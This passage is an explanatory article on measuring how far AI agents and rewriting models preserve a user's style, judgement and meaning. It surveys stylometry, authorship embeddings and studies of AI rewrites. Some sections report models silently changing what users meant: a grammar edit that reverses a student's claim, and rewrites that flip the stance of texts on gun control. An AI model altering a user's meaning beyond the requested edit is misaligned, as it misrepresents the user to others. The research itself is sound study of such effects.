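# How far AI agents reproduce and amplify a user's style, standards and judgement

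## What would it mean for an agent to reproduce or amplify its user?

People have begun to hand whole tasks, such as answering a week of email, to AI agents. An AI agent is a system that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps, with little or no human input. The user is the person on whose behalf it writes, decides or acts. Economists call that person the principal, and they have long studied how far a broker or a manager follows the wishes of whoever hired them. AI agents raise further questions because they also write in the user's name and because many users share the same few models. Users' letters and decisions could become more alike if those models have tendencies of their own, or more different if agents exaggerate what they pick up about each person.

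Such agents are now consumer products. *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know* (CBS News, October 2026) reports that Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots were already popular when Anthropic previewed its competitor. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) describes an agent that sends a brief each morning, watches the user's connected apps through the day, keeps working on tasks while the user is away, and checks with the user before acting on their behalf. In a sample exchange on the product page, Anthropic's *Claude Duet*, a business owner tells the agent to send a pitch deck to an investor, and the agent drafts the covering email and asks whether to send it from the owner. In TechRadar's *I gave Muse access to my personal data*, a journalist reports that Muse found an important message he had missed, drafted a reply, edited it with him and sent it.

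OpenAI promises in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (2 December 2026) that dots "get things done your way". Testing such a promise requires saying what a person's way consists of.

### Style, standards and judgement

Suppose the user gets a message from a supplier who wants to deliver two weeks late. Her style consists of the recurring habits of language that mark her writing, apart from its content. She might open with the first name and no greeting, for example, and rarely go over four lines. Her standards are what she accepts or rejects as good enough, in quality of work and in conduct. She would not quote a contract clause without looking it up, or pretend that the message had only just reached her. Her judgement is how she weighs considerations and chooses when no rule settles the matter. Here she has to weigh eight good years with this supplier against a customer who is waiting,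 and someone else in her position might reasonably choose differently.

Fidelity is how closely the agent's output matches what the user would have written, chosen or done. A single score for it would be misleading, as the example of the supplier's message shows. A four-line reply in exactly her style could grant a delay she would have refused, and the supplier, who knows her mostly from her emails, would be unlikely to notice. A stiff, wordy reply that refused the delay would probably do her less harm, though it would score worse on style.

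Fidelity to a user also differs from the quality of the work. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that carry out digital work, describes two analysts who draw different forecasts from the same report because they weigh uncertainty differently. Both forecasts may meet professional standards, but an agent that represents the first analyst has failed if it recommends the second analyst's forecast. An agent that predicts a person faithfully will also reproduce that person's mistakes. Xu and colleagues would therefore score agreement with the person separately from the quality of the work. They would use cases held back from the agent, which the person decides with information comparable to the agent's.

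### How an agent learns about its user

Xu and colleagues divide an agent into two parts, a model and a harness. The model interprets text and proposes what to do next. The harness is the software around the model, which selects what the model reads, carries out the actions it proposes, keeps notes between sessions and handles errors. For the supplier's message, the harness fetches the email and perhaps some earlier correspondence. The model then proposes a reply or a further step, such as opening the contract. The harness carries out the step and feeds back the result, and the loop continues until the reply is ready. So when the model writes, its information about the user comes from the text the harness supplies and from whatever training has left in its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds.

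An agent can get information about its user in four ways. The user can give instructions ("keep replies short, never agree to a new deadline without asking me"). She can supply examples, such as twenty of her old replies, for the model to imitate. The harness can store a memory of past conversations, corrections and facts about her, and look up the entries that seem relevant to the current message. Or a developer can fine-tune the model, which means training its weights further, on her writing. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, sorts the techniques into prompting, retrieval and training. Instructions and examples are both prompting, and memory works by retrieval.

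These routes differ in what they convey well. An instruction can convey only what the user can put into words, so it suits a firm rule better than a habit of phrasing, which few people could describe in themselves. Examples convey such habits without anyone having to describe them, but they are weaker on judgement, because an old email records what she decided and usually leaves out what she considered. Memory can become outdated in parts. Xu and colleagues point out that a convention for a report may lapse when its audience changes, while the procedure for checking its figures stays useful. They also want memory to keep a user's preferences separate from commitments and permissions, so that an agent does not mistake "she usually says yes to this client" for authority to say yes. Fine-tuning builds the user's patterns into the model itself. According to *Reflections and New Directions for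 Human-Centered Large Language Models*, training methods need a lot of data from each person, which is often scarce, use much more computation than prompting or retrieval, and risk overfitting, which is learning the quirks of the sample along with the general pattern. For example, a model trained on a year of her client correspondence might write to her brother the way she writes to clients.

### What the instructions leave out

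All four routes together still leave a gap, which is easiest to see in instructions. Imas, Lee and Misra, in *Agentic Interactions*, treat the prompt as what economists call an incomplete contract, because nobody can write down what to do in every contingency. People also leave out things they could have said. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites an experiment in which annotators who had to convey fully specified instructions through a chat interface did so completely only 34% of the time.

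The model default, which is how a model writes or decides when it has no information about the user, fills the gap. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how well defaults meet requirements that a prompt leaves out. They collected twenty plausible requirements for each of three tasks (explaining code, advising on trips and writing product descriptions), wrote prompts that each stated ten of them, and checked the outputs of GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B against all twenty. The models met an unstated requirement with at least 98% accuracy in 41.1% of cases, but on average accuracy was 22.6% lower when the prompt left a requirement out. The models guessed well on format (70.7%) and badly on requirements that apply only under some condition (22.9%), such as warning a traveller about the weather.

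Much of a person's judgement is conditional in that way, such as giving way on price unless the customer has paid late before. The 41.1% figure probably also overstates how well a personal agent would do. An independent annotator had found the experiment's requirements important for the task, so a model could meet many of them by doing what most people want. That doesn't help it guess what one particular woman wants from one particular supplier. Newer models presumably guess better, but they cannot infer a preference if nothing they read contains evidence of it.

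Writing longer instructions helps less than users might hope. When Yang and colleagues put more requirements into the same prompt, the models followed each one less reliably, with accuracy falling by as much as 19%. Many instructions are also unnecessary, since the models already met 65.2% of the requirements in developers' existing prompts without being told. A model's default behaviour can also change between versions. Between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o, the chance that outputs would be easy to skim fell by 48% when the prompt did not ask for it. A user who relied on that default would have seen her agent's behaviour change under the same instructions.

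A model's defaults affect its choices as well as its prose. In *The Basic B\*\*\*\* Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o choose between two pages that a Facebook user already followed, fifty times for each of 1,000 users. With no information about the user, the model leaned towards the more popular page, and its choices were 0.21 standard deviations less distinctive than random picks from the same pairs. Giving it a description of the user and ten of their other pages reduced the gap to 0.08. Both effects are small, and the random picks are a stand-in for human choice, since nobody asked the users to choose. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if the model relies on its defaults where it lacks information about the user.

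### A yardstick

To say whether agents copy, flatten or exaggerate their users, it helps to put numbers on both sides. Suppose ten requests for a meeting arrive during the week. Let u be the number that a user would have declined herself, and a the number that her agent declines. Across many users, a simple description of the relation is

a = c + b·u + noise

The constant c is the same for every user. The slope b is how much the agent's score changes, on average, when the user's own score rises by one. Noise is variation between runs that is unrelated to the user. An agent that copies its user faithfully has c = 0 and b = 1. If b is below 1, there is compression, meaning that agents differ less than their users do, and if b is above 1, there is amplification, meaning that they differ more. If b = 0, the user has no effect and every agent declines c requests, which is the model's default.

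Three hypothetical users would decline 2, 5 and 8 requests, and we average each agent's results over many runs to remove noise.

| Agents | User at 2 | User at 5 | User at 8 | b | c | Average miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 2 | 5 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Compressing | 4 | 5 | 6 | 1/3 | 3.33 | 1.33 |
| Shifting | 4 | 7 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Amplifying | 0.5 | 5 | 9.5 | 1.5 | −2.5 | 1 |

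The slope b is 2/6, because the outer two users differ by 6 and their compressing agents differ by 2. The constant c is not in general the size of the error. An agent's systematic departure from its own user is c + (b − 1)·u. For the compressing agents, this is +2 for the first user, 0 for the second and −2 for the third, so the second user would report that her agent matches her.

The last column shows that the shifting agents are furthest from their users, even though they preserve every difference between users, while the amplifying agents are the closest of the three unfaithful sets. How close agents are to their users is a separate matter from whether they preserve the differences between users, so a study that measures only closeness cannot show whether those differences are preserved.

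When b lies between 0 and 1, the equation can be read as a weighted average. The compressing agents behave as if they gave one third of the weight to the user and two thirds to a default of 5. In the example this default matches the average user, but it need not. With the same weights and a default of 9, the agents would decline 6.7, 7.7 and 8.7 requests, which is just as compressed but too unfriendly for every user. A change in the average therefore does not establish compression. Matz and colleagues found a systematic drift towards popular pages, but on its own this could come from c, from b or from both.

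A wider spread doesn't establish amplification either. As Imas and colleagues note, identical prompts still produce a range of outcomes, because language models generate text partly at random. Suppose that on a single run the three agents decline 6, 1 and 8 requests. Their variance is 8.67, compared with 6 for the users, but the slope b is still 1/3. If the noise is unrelated to u, the variance of a is b² times the variance of u, plus the variance of the noise, or 0.67 + 8. Almost all of the spread is therefore chance, and the agent of the user who would have declined five requests declined only one. So the wide dispersion among negotiating agents in *Agentic Interactions* (2026) counts as amplification only to the extent that it tracks differences among the people who instructed them. Measuring that takes repeated runs for each user and far more than three users, since a slope from three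 points is close to worthless in practice.

Noise in the user's own answers has the opposite effect. Someone who declines four of ten requests on Monday might decline six of the same ten on Thursday. If users' true scores have a variance of 6 and a single week's answers add random variance of 2, even an agent that copies the true scores perfectly will show a measured slope of 6/8, or 0.75. Mild compression in a study may therefore come partly from asking each person only once.

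There is no reason to expect b to be the same for everything an agent does. It might be near 1 for the length of emails and near 0 for the readiness to refuse a supplier. Estimating it for style first requires a similarity measure to express closeness as a number. A user cannot estimate b from her own case alone. She can compare what her agent did with what she would have done, but she can't tell whether a difference of two is a shift that applies to every user or a pull that affects only unusual ones.

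The equation also leaves out variety within one person's choices. In the Facebook study by Matz and colleagues, the agent given a description of the user kept more of what set that user apart, but it spread its choices over fewer topics than the uninformed agent did. Variety fell by 0.31 standard deviations with the description and by 0.21 without it. The informed agent apparently kept to what was most typical of each person. An agent could likewise match a user's average number of refusals but turn down the same kind of request every time, when the user would have made exceptions.

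People also use "amplify" in an everyday sense, for an agent that lets a user do far more, such as answering 500 emails a week instead of 50, all to the same standard. "Scale" is a better word for this, because b may be exactly 1 while the user's standard is applied more often. Scale still affects other people. If she promises more than she can deliver in one email out of fifty, a perfectly faithful agent increases her broken promises from one a week to ten.

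## How can closeness to a person's writing style be measured?

Most measures of closeness in style come from authorship verification, which uses style alone to test whether two texts have the same author. Forensic linguists use it on disputed messages. Other measures rely on language models, human readers or AI-text detectors, and the results often conflict.

### Counts of common words and punctuation

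Stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, traditionally counts function words such as "the", "and", "but" and "of". These words mostly do grammatical work, so their rates depend less on the topic than those of nouns and verbs do. The analyst picks a list of them, counts each one in both texts and divides by the length of the text. Each text then becomes a list of frequencies, x or y, and cosine similarity compares the two lists:

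cos(x, y) = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ) / (√(x₁² + … + xₙ²) · √(y₁² + … + yₙ²))

The result is 1 if both texts use the listed words in the same proportions, and 0 if they share none of them. The same formula works for punctuation marks.

Suppose that in every 1,000 words a user writes "the" 50 times, "and" 20 times and "but" 10 times, while her agent writes them 50, 30 and 4 times. Their cosine similarity is (2,500 + 600 + 40) / (54.8 × 58.4), or 0.98. This looks like a near-perfect match, although the agent uses "but" less than half as often as she does, because the most common word, "the", contributes most of the sum.

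The usual remedy is to standardise each frequency by subtracting its average over many writers and dividing by its standard deviation. If the averages are 55, 25 and 6 and the standard deviations 5, 5 and 2, the user's list becomes (−1, −1, 2) and the agent's (−1, 1, −1). The cosine falls to −0.47. *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics* (2026) calls this measure Cosine Delta. The classic alternative, Burrows's Delta, adds up the gaps between the standardised figures, here 0 + 2 + 3 = 5. *Boosting word frequencies in authorship attribution* (2022) found that Cosine Delta clearly beat Burrows's Delta, and recommends a list of roughly 800 to 900 words.

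Lists that long need long texts, because a word that the user writes ten times in 1,000 words will be missing from most of her forty-word emails. Counts also miss how a feature is used. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) describes the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife and then emailed her family in her name for almost three years. He had noticed her frequent semicolons and copied them. Linguists identified the imitation because she used semicolons for a different syntactic purpose than he did, a difference that a simple count would have missed.

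### Trained authorship embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text. *Learning Universal Authorship Representations* (Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues, 2021) introduced LUAR, a network that computes 512 numbers from a collection of one person's texts. During training, it takes short excerpts from up to 16 documents, turns each into numbers and combines them. Each training batch holds 256 collections, two by each of 128 authors, and training adjusts the network so that the cosine similarity is high for two collections by the same author and low for all other pairs. The main version was trained on texts by a million Reddit users. Because nobody specifies which features matter, the network can pick up habits that no analyst would have listed, but its similarity score comes without an explanation.

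LUAR works less well on writing that is very different from its training data. When Rivera Soto and colleagues trained it on Amazon reviews and tested it on Reddit comments, it ranked the right author among the first eight candidates 24% of the time, compared with 66% for the version trained on Reddit. The Reddit version transferred better to other kinds of text. Topic also affects LUAR's results, and completely separating style from topic "may be beyond reach", according to *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023). In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested six embeddings on short personal texts such as wedding vows and apologies. LUAR did best, but it ranked the true author first among 81 people only 45% of the time.

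### Language models as judges

A language model can also compare texts directly and give its reasons, which makes it convenient but easy to trust too much. *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 636 sets of texts from eight kinds of writing. For each set, the judge had to pick which of two candidates was closer in style to a reference text. GPT-4.1 was right 96% of the time when the wrong candidate came from another author and another kind of writing, and 81% when it came from another author writing the same kind of text. In the test most relevant to agents, both candidates came from the same model, which had seen a sample of the author's writing for only one of them. GPT-4.1 picked the personalised text 68% of the time and BLEU, a simple count of shared word sequences, picked it 63% of the time, a difference within the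 margin of error. The style embedding StyleDistance picked it 58% of the time. Some of these misses may be due to the writing model, which may have failed to reproduce the author's style in the personalised text.

Small models are close to useless as judges of style. When Jangra and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B choose between the two candidates, it was right 51% of the time. Verdicts can also depend on which text comes first. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), which studied general comparisons of answers rather than style, found that swapping the order changed 32% of a very small model's verdicts and 15% of MiniMax-M2.7's, so every comparison is worth running in both orders.

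The strongest models of late 2026 are much better at identifying authors, at least those they know. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text, with no list of candidate authors and no web access, and asked who wrote it. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of 15,000 anonymous conference reviews that had never been public. But Claude Opus 5.5 named the author of fewer than 2% of texts by people it said it did not know at all. Most users of a personal agent have published little, so a judge has to learn their style from samples, which this experiment did not test.

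### Human readers

Readers trained in writing agree more about style than general readers do. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) had 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers compare excerpts by AI and by expert human writers. When the AI worked from a prompt, the trained readers strongly favoured the human excerpts on stylistic fidelity (their odds of picking the AI text were 0.16), while the general readers had no preference. Agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.58 among the trained readers and 0.10 among the general readers. The average judgement of general readers is therefore mostly noise as a measure of style.

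For an agent that answers email, the readers who matter are people who know the user. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a chat system to imitate one of themselves from ten years of messages, then had friends and colleagues chat with both the system and the real person. The participants identified the real person in 13 of 20 rounds. This result is consistent with guessing, but also with a true success rate of about 80%, so the experiment is too small to show much. In *IMPersona* (2025), where acquaintances also did the judging, the best system based on prompting alone passed as the person 25% of the time. Wellyanto and colleagues also describe an experiment in which imitations failed with acquaintances but did far better with strangers, so tests on strangers probably overstate how well an agent imitates its user.

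### AI-text detectors

Detectors such as Pangram and GPTZero estimate whether a machine wrote a text. They are very good at this when the text is entirely human or entirely AI-written. Desai and colleagues report that Pangram 4.1 caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts and flagged none of 9,687 human ones. Mixed authorship, as when a user edits her agent's drafts, is harder to detect. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very few false alarms on essays from before ChatGPT when only the label "AI" counted, but about ten times as many for GPTZero when "mixed" and low-confidence labels also counted.

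Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would only partly measure how close an agent's writing is to the user's, because it would pass emails that sounded exactly like the user's brother.

### Floor and ceiling

These scores can be interpreted only by comparison with typical scores on the same measure. In *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* (2025), a general-purpose text embedding gave passages from books by different authors an average similarity of 0.736, and passages from different books by the same author 0.787. A score of 0.75 on that measure is close to the average for different authors, whereas with LUAR on blog posts it is about the similarity between posts by the same person.

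The floor is the score that different people's texts get, and the ceiling is the score that one person's own texts get. With both in hand, any score can be put on a common scale:

position = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

On this scale, a stranger's text scores 0 on average and the person's own text scores 1. Both reference points have to be calculated from the same kind and amount of text as the text being scored. On the blog posts just mentioned, LUAR's floor, the raw score that maps to 0, is 0.398 when the comparison uses one post and 0.626 when it pools five. A user could set up the scale with a few dozen of her old emails and some by a colleague who writes to the same clients.

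### An experiment with fifty bloggers

*PERSONALBENCH* (Sawant, August 2026) applied this approach to prompted imitation. It uses 50 people who blogged between 1999 and 2004 and wrote at least 250 posts each. For each blogger, the open model Qwen 3 32B wrote about five topics using each of four methods, producing 1,000 texts. The first method, a control, gave the model only a neutral summary of what the post should be about. The second added five of the blogger's posts and an instruction to match their style. In the third, the model wrote a style profile from up to ten of the blogger's posts, then worked from the profile alone. The fourth gave it samples from the blogger, samples from three others whose styles it should avoid, and figures such as average sentence length.

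Sawant scored the results using LUAR, a count of 60 function words, and a second model, GLM-4 32B, as the judge. The judge drew up five yes-or-no style traits for each blogger and checked each text for them. In a separate call, it assessed whether the text and a real post could have the same author. The function-word floor and ceiling come from an earlier version of the study, *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (Sawant, April 2026).

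| Texts compared with the blogger | LUAR | Function words | Traits present | Judged same author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control, topic only | 0.484 | 0.741 | 0.384 | 22% |
| Five example posts | 0.508 | 0.749 | 0.433 | 31% |
| Style profile | 0.502 | 0.761 | 0.542 | 29% |
| Samples with contrasts | 0.494 | 0.752 | 0.447 | 36% |
| Other bloggers (floor) | 0.626 | 0.695 | 0.390 | 7% |
| Same blogger (ceiling) | 0.756 | 0.742 | 0.427 | 30% |

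On LUAR, every method scores below the floor. The best method, which uses five example posts, has a position of −0.91, so its imitations are almost as far below a random stranger as the real blogger is above one. All the information about the blogger gained at most 0.024 over the control. On function words, the results are nearly the opposite. The control already has a position of 0.98, although the model knew nothing about the person, and the style profile reaches 1.40. Function words are therefore of little use for measuring imitation, because generic text matches the real author on them.

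The prompting did have an effect, since generated texts imitating the same blogger had an average similarity of 0.932, compared with 0.858 for texts imitating different bloggers. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a random pair of texts by, or imitating, the same blogger gets a higher similarity than a random pair by, or imitating, different bloggers. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. LUAR's AUC was 0.918 for the generated texts. For the bloggers' real posts, it was 0.76 with single posts and 0.96 with five pooled.

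Imitations can be easy to sort by target and still be further from their targets than strangers are. Suppose two bloggers are on a map, Ann at (0, 0) and Ben at (4, 0), and the imitations of Ann all lie very near (1.8, 10) and those of Ben very near (2.2, 10). Anyone can sort the two clusters, but Ann is 10.2 away from the imitations of her and only 4 away from Ben. She is also very slightly closer to the imitations of her than to those of Ben. Under LUAR, generated texts were likewise slightly closer to their targets than to other bloggers, with average similarities of 0.497 and 0.459 and an AUC of 0.632.

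In terms of the earlier yardstick, the map shows a slope b of 0.1 from left to right and a large constant c upwards. The real data fit that pattern, since texts imitating different bloggers were much more alike (0.858) than the bloggers' own posts (0.626). Some of the sorting might reflect subject matter, because each blogger's topics came from their own posts. But topic is probably not the main cause, because simple word overlap reached an AUC of only 0.54 in Sawant's tests.

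### Three ways to get a flattering result

The wording of the task can leak the author's style. Sawant first used the opening sentence of each real post as the writing prompt, and the judge accepted 50% of the control texts as the blogger's own, although the model that wrote them had no other information about the blogger. With neutral summaries as prompts, this fell to 22%. The leak also changed the ranking of the methods. Adding five example posts appeared to lower the share of traits present by 0.080 when the prompts were opening sentences, but raised it by 0.049 when they were summaries. The same leak occurs when a user tests her agent by pasting in the first line of an old email and asking for the rest.

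A judge can also reward the thing that the imitator was told to do. Imitations written from the style profile scored 0.542 on traits, well above the 0.427 of the blogger's real posts, even though an imitation cannot be more like the author than the author is. Sawant explains that the profile and the traits both come from asking a language model to list what stands out in someone's posts, so the writing model had in effect been given the marking criteria. Using a different model as the judge did not prevent this. The criteria were also inconsistent. When the judge listed traits for the same blogger again, the overlap between lists (shared traits divided by all traits on either list) averaged 0.22, which means that fewer than two in five of the traits on one list also appeared on the other. Other bloggers' posts scored 0.390, so the traits hardly distinguished the blogger from anyone else.

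The same-author verdicts have a floor and ceiling that are further apart, at 7% and 30%. Oddly, though, the judge accepted topic-only machine text three times as often as a real post by another blogger. One likely reason is that the machine text was about the same subject as the post beside it, and the judge may not have ignored topic as instructed.

The choice of measure can change which method scores best. With traits alone, the style profile would have clearly won, while with LUAR alone, the methods would have been about equal. Across the 1,000 texts, the correlation was 0.013 between LUAR and traits, 0.026 between LUAR and function words, and 0.067 between function words and traits. Sawant concludes that the measures capture different things. That may be right, but scores for single short texts are noisy, which would also produce low correlations. Either way, one measure cannot replace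 another. Combining several helps somewhat. In the study by Jangra and colleagues, a weighted vote of four measures that need little compute was right 78% of the time, against 73% for the best of them alone, though adding such measures to GPT-4.1 brought no reliable gain.

### How far to trust the result

One independent researcher produced PersonalBench using two small open models, compressed to run on a single desktop-class chip. A smaller run with GLM-4 as the writer (10 bloggers, 150 texts) also stayed below the floor, at 0.417 to 0.576. The blogs are over twenty years old and all in English, and nobody checked the judge against human readers. The April and August papers report identical scores for the five-example method, although the April paper describes it as having no explicit instruction to match the style and the August paper prints such an instruction.

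*Catch Me If You Can?* (2025), which combined authorship tests with AI detection on four collections of everyday writing, also found that models given examples struggle to reproduce personal style, most of all in informal text. Zeng and Nini got a similar result with GPT-4o on emails, text messages and tweets. It is unclear whether this holds for the frontier models of December 2026. In the study by Desai and colleagues, Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. This shows that these models' default writing is still recognisable, but the texts were not attempts to imitate a particular person.

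### Machine-written, or not this person?

If LUAR detected only that a text was not by this person, a completely failed imitation should score about as badly as a stranger's writing. The scores below the floor suggest that LUAR also detects something that distinguishes generated text from all the human posts.

There is good evidence that closeness to a person's writing style can be measured. In *Few-Shot Detection of Machine-Generated Text using Style Representations*, Rivera Soto, Koch and colleagues (2024) found that features that distinguish human authors from one another also distinguish humans from models, even when the models were told to copy a particular reviewer. Zeng and Nini found that LUAR, a model that compares authors' writing styles, rejected GPT-4o's imitations more reliably than genuine texts by other people, with a 69% higher rate of correct rejections on emails. The imitations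 were less repetitive than the human texts and used a wider range of words, and Zeng and Nini suggest that LUAR may be detecting AI text by accident.

In an April paper, Sawant argues against this reading, citing three results that a pure machine detector would not produce. LUAR sorted generated texts by target with an AUC of 0.918, scored Qwen's texts as more similar to each other (0.918) than to GLM-4's (0.753), and spread GLM-4's four methods over a range of 0.16. These results show that LUAR is more than a machine detector, but not that the gap to human writing mainly reflects personal style, because a large machine component plus a small personal one would produce all three. Texts by the two models were in fact more alike than posts by two different bloggers.

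One way to separate the components is to ignore the absolute score and test only whether an imitation is closer to its target than to other people. This largely cancels out whatever makes all generated text look alike. The imitations had an AUC of 0.632 on this test, compared with 0.96 for real posts. The imitation figure is probably a little too low because it appears to include the control texts, which were generated with no information about the blogger except a topic. But it suggests that weak personal resemblance would remain a problem even if LUAR were not sensitive to machine text.

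In new experiments, people could write posts from the same neutral summaries that the model received. If their posts also fell below the floor, the cause would be the artificial task, because real blog posts aren't written from summaries. Researchers could also vary the settings that control how repetitive a model's text is, or look only at imitations that a good detector classifies as human. If the resulting texts rose to the floor but were no closer to their target blogger than to other bloggers, the model would have learned to write like a person, but not like that blogger.

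## What happens to a person's voice and meaning when a model drafts or edits?

A model imitating a blogger from five old posts has little to work from. Most people who write with AI give it more. Some ask the model to improve a finished draft, while others edit a draft the model wrote. Either way, the text includes some of the person's own words or decisions, so one might expect it to keep more of their voice.

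### Polishing a finished story

Suppose someone writes this (invented) sentence about a bad week:

> I didn't sleep much that week because Dad's boiler packed in and I had to ring round everyone, and I'm rubbish on the phone.

She asks an assistant to improve it, and it returns:

> Sleep was scarce that week—my father's boiler had failed, and the responsibility of finding an engineer fell to me, despite a lifelong discomfort with phone calls.

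The second version is competent prose, but it drops both contractions, the word "because" and all three uses of "I". Its words are longer, it adds a dash and a comma, and it replaces plainer wording with two abstract nouns, "responsibility" and "discomfort". The claims have also shifted a little. The writer said she was bad on the phone, but in the new sentence she has always disliked phone calls.

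In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) measured changes of this kind in 300 first-person stories, averaging 244 words, from oral histories, Reddit and similar sources. In March 2026, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote every story three times: once to improve it while preserving its meaning, once simply to rewrite it, and once to improve it while preserving "the author's voice and emotional tone". Van Nuenen compared the 2,700 rewrites with the originals on 13 markers, such as contractions, commas, word length and the share of function words.

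When asked simply to improve the story, all three models moved each of the 13 markers in the same direction. Averaged over the models, contractions fell by 31% and first-person pronouns by 9%. Commas rose by 67%, and the share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. A standard measure of vocabulary diversity rose by 53%, so the rewrites repeated words much less. On a separate set of markers, "because" and similar words became rarer, while abstract nouns and phrases like "looking back" became more common. Narrators who had been in the middle of events now reflected on them from a distance.

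The table gives the average size of the change across the 13 markers, in standard deviations. By convention, 0.8 counts as large.

| Request | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve | 0.60 | 1.29 | 1.45 | 1.11 |
| Rewrite | 0.78 | 1.15 | 1.57 | 1.16 |
| Improve, keeping the voice | 0.37 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.76 |

Asking models to keep the writer's voice made the changes 32% smaller, but switching models could reduce them more. GPT-5.4 changed the stories less without that request than either of the other models did with it.

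Most of the changes kept the same direction under the voice request, but for GPT-5.4 and Claude, two of the 13 markers reversed, so the rewrites had shorter sentences and slightly more contractions than the originals. The request reduced the loss of first-person pronouns and function words by only 10 to 15%, but the increases in word length and emotional vocabulary by about 55%. Van Nuenen infers that users have more control over what a model adds than over what it removes. Contractions don't fit this well, since the models remove them by default and the request brought them back. Perhaps the request works best on features that people commonly associate with voice.

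Asking a model to keep the writer's voice can also produce a voice the writer never had. In a story about messaging a stranger online, Claude added "Something inside me shifted." The sentence about the boiler might come back as "I barely slept that week. Dad's boiler had packed in, and guess who got to ring round everyone? Me, who'd rather face a bear than a phone." This version sounds like a person, but a more theatrical one than the original writer.

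The size of the change also depended on the original text. Contractions fell by 1.15 standard deviations in transcripts of speech, 0.53 in Reddit posts and 0.11 in written recollections, which were already formal. This is compression, because the writers furthest from the models' usual register moved the most. Claude reduced the variance of 78% of the 58 stylistic features that van Nuenen tested, by a median of 26%. Noise can only add to the variance, so the slope b for a feature whose variance fell by 26% can be at most √0.74, or 0.86.

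The rewrites also became hard to trace to their originals. A program that matched each rewrite to one of the 300 originals by style alone was right for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's, compared with 0.3% for random guessing. The texts are short, and the experiment included no human editors. A professional copy editor would presumably also make some stories harder to trace.

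### Does the meaning survive?

Van Nuenen concluded that the rewrites changed form much more than content. On an embedding designed to reflect content, random pairs of stories had an average similarity of 0.22, while GPT-5.4's rewrites scored 0.90 against their originals, Claude's 0.85 and Gemini's 0.84. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used what appears to be the same embedding but reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that models consistently alter what people mean.

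Abdulhai and colleagues used 86 essays on self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their essay after receiving written feedback from an expert. The researchers gave the same first drafts and feedback to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, with instructions that ranged from making a general revision to correcting the grammar. On a map of the essays' embeddings, the students' revisions moved the essays a short way in many directions. The models' revisions moved them further, mostly in one direction, into a region with no human essays. When asked for a general revision, the models also cut pronouns by 40 to 60%, while the students usually changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%.

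The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they use different standards of comparison. Random pairs of stories set a very low baseline. A story about a break-up and one about pricing health insurance have almost nothing in common, so any rewrite that stays on its subject will score far above such a pair. For embeddings scaled to length 1, a similarity of s corresponds to a distance of √(2 − 2s), so 0.84 becomes 0.57 and 0.22 becomes 1.25. A typical Gemini rewrite is therefore almost half as far from its original as an unrelated story is, so its similarity score hardly shows that the meaning survived intact.

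The author's own revision is closer to what a user would care about. It serves the same purpose as the ceiling in the previous section, and van Nuenen's experiment has no equivalent. It is an imperfect standard, because students revising an essay for a study may change as little as they can, and some of the essays probably needed more work than they got.

The claim that even light edits alter meaning needs qualifying. In the experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, the prompt for "minimal" edits was actually "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count." Without the expert's feedback, this prompt moved the essays by an average of 0.35 for Gemini and 0.24 for GPT-5-mini, while an instruction to revise for grammar moved them by only 0.04 and 0.05. Measured on a second embedding, adding the feedback roughly tripled the effect of the grammar instruction for both models. This is unsurprising,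 because experts often commented on claims and evidence, so the models had to reconcile a request to fix the grammar with advice to improve the argument. A user who wants only corrections can apparently get close to that by asking only for corrections.

Small average shifts can hide serious errors. One student argued that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", and Claude Haiku's grammar edit changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". The edit reverses the comparison that supports the student's conclusion. But the sentence keeps its topic and most of its structure, so its embedding would probably change only slightly.

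Measuring stance directly avoids this problem. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) used a classifier to judge the stance of human texts and of a model's versions of them. With GPT-5.6 Luna, 20.8% of texts against gun control became texts in favour of it, while 0.6% went the other way. On feminism, the figures were 18.8% and 0.9%. On the death penalty, the model shifted texts towards opposition instead, with 11.2% of supporting texts becoming opposed and only 1.6% of opposing texts becoming supportive. For half of the 14 sets of texts, neither rate was above 9%. Some of the apparent reversals will be classifier errors, but the errors would have to be very lopsided to produce such differences.

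### Writing with a model at hand

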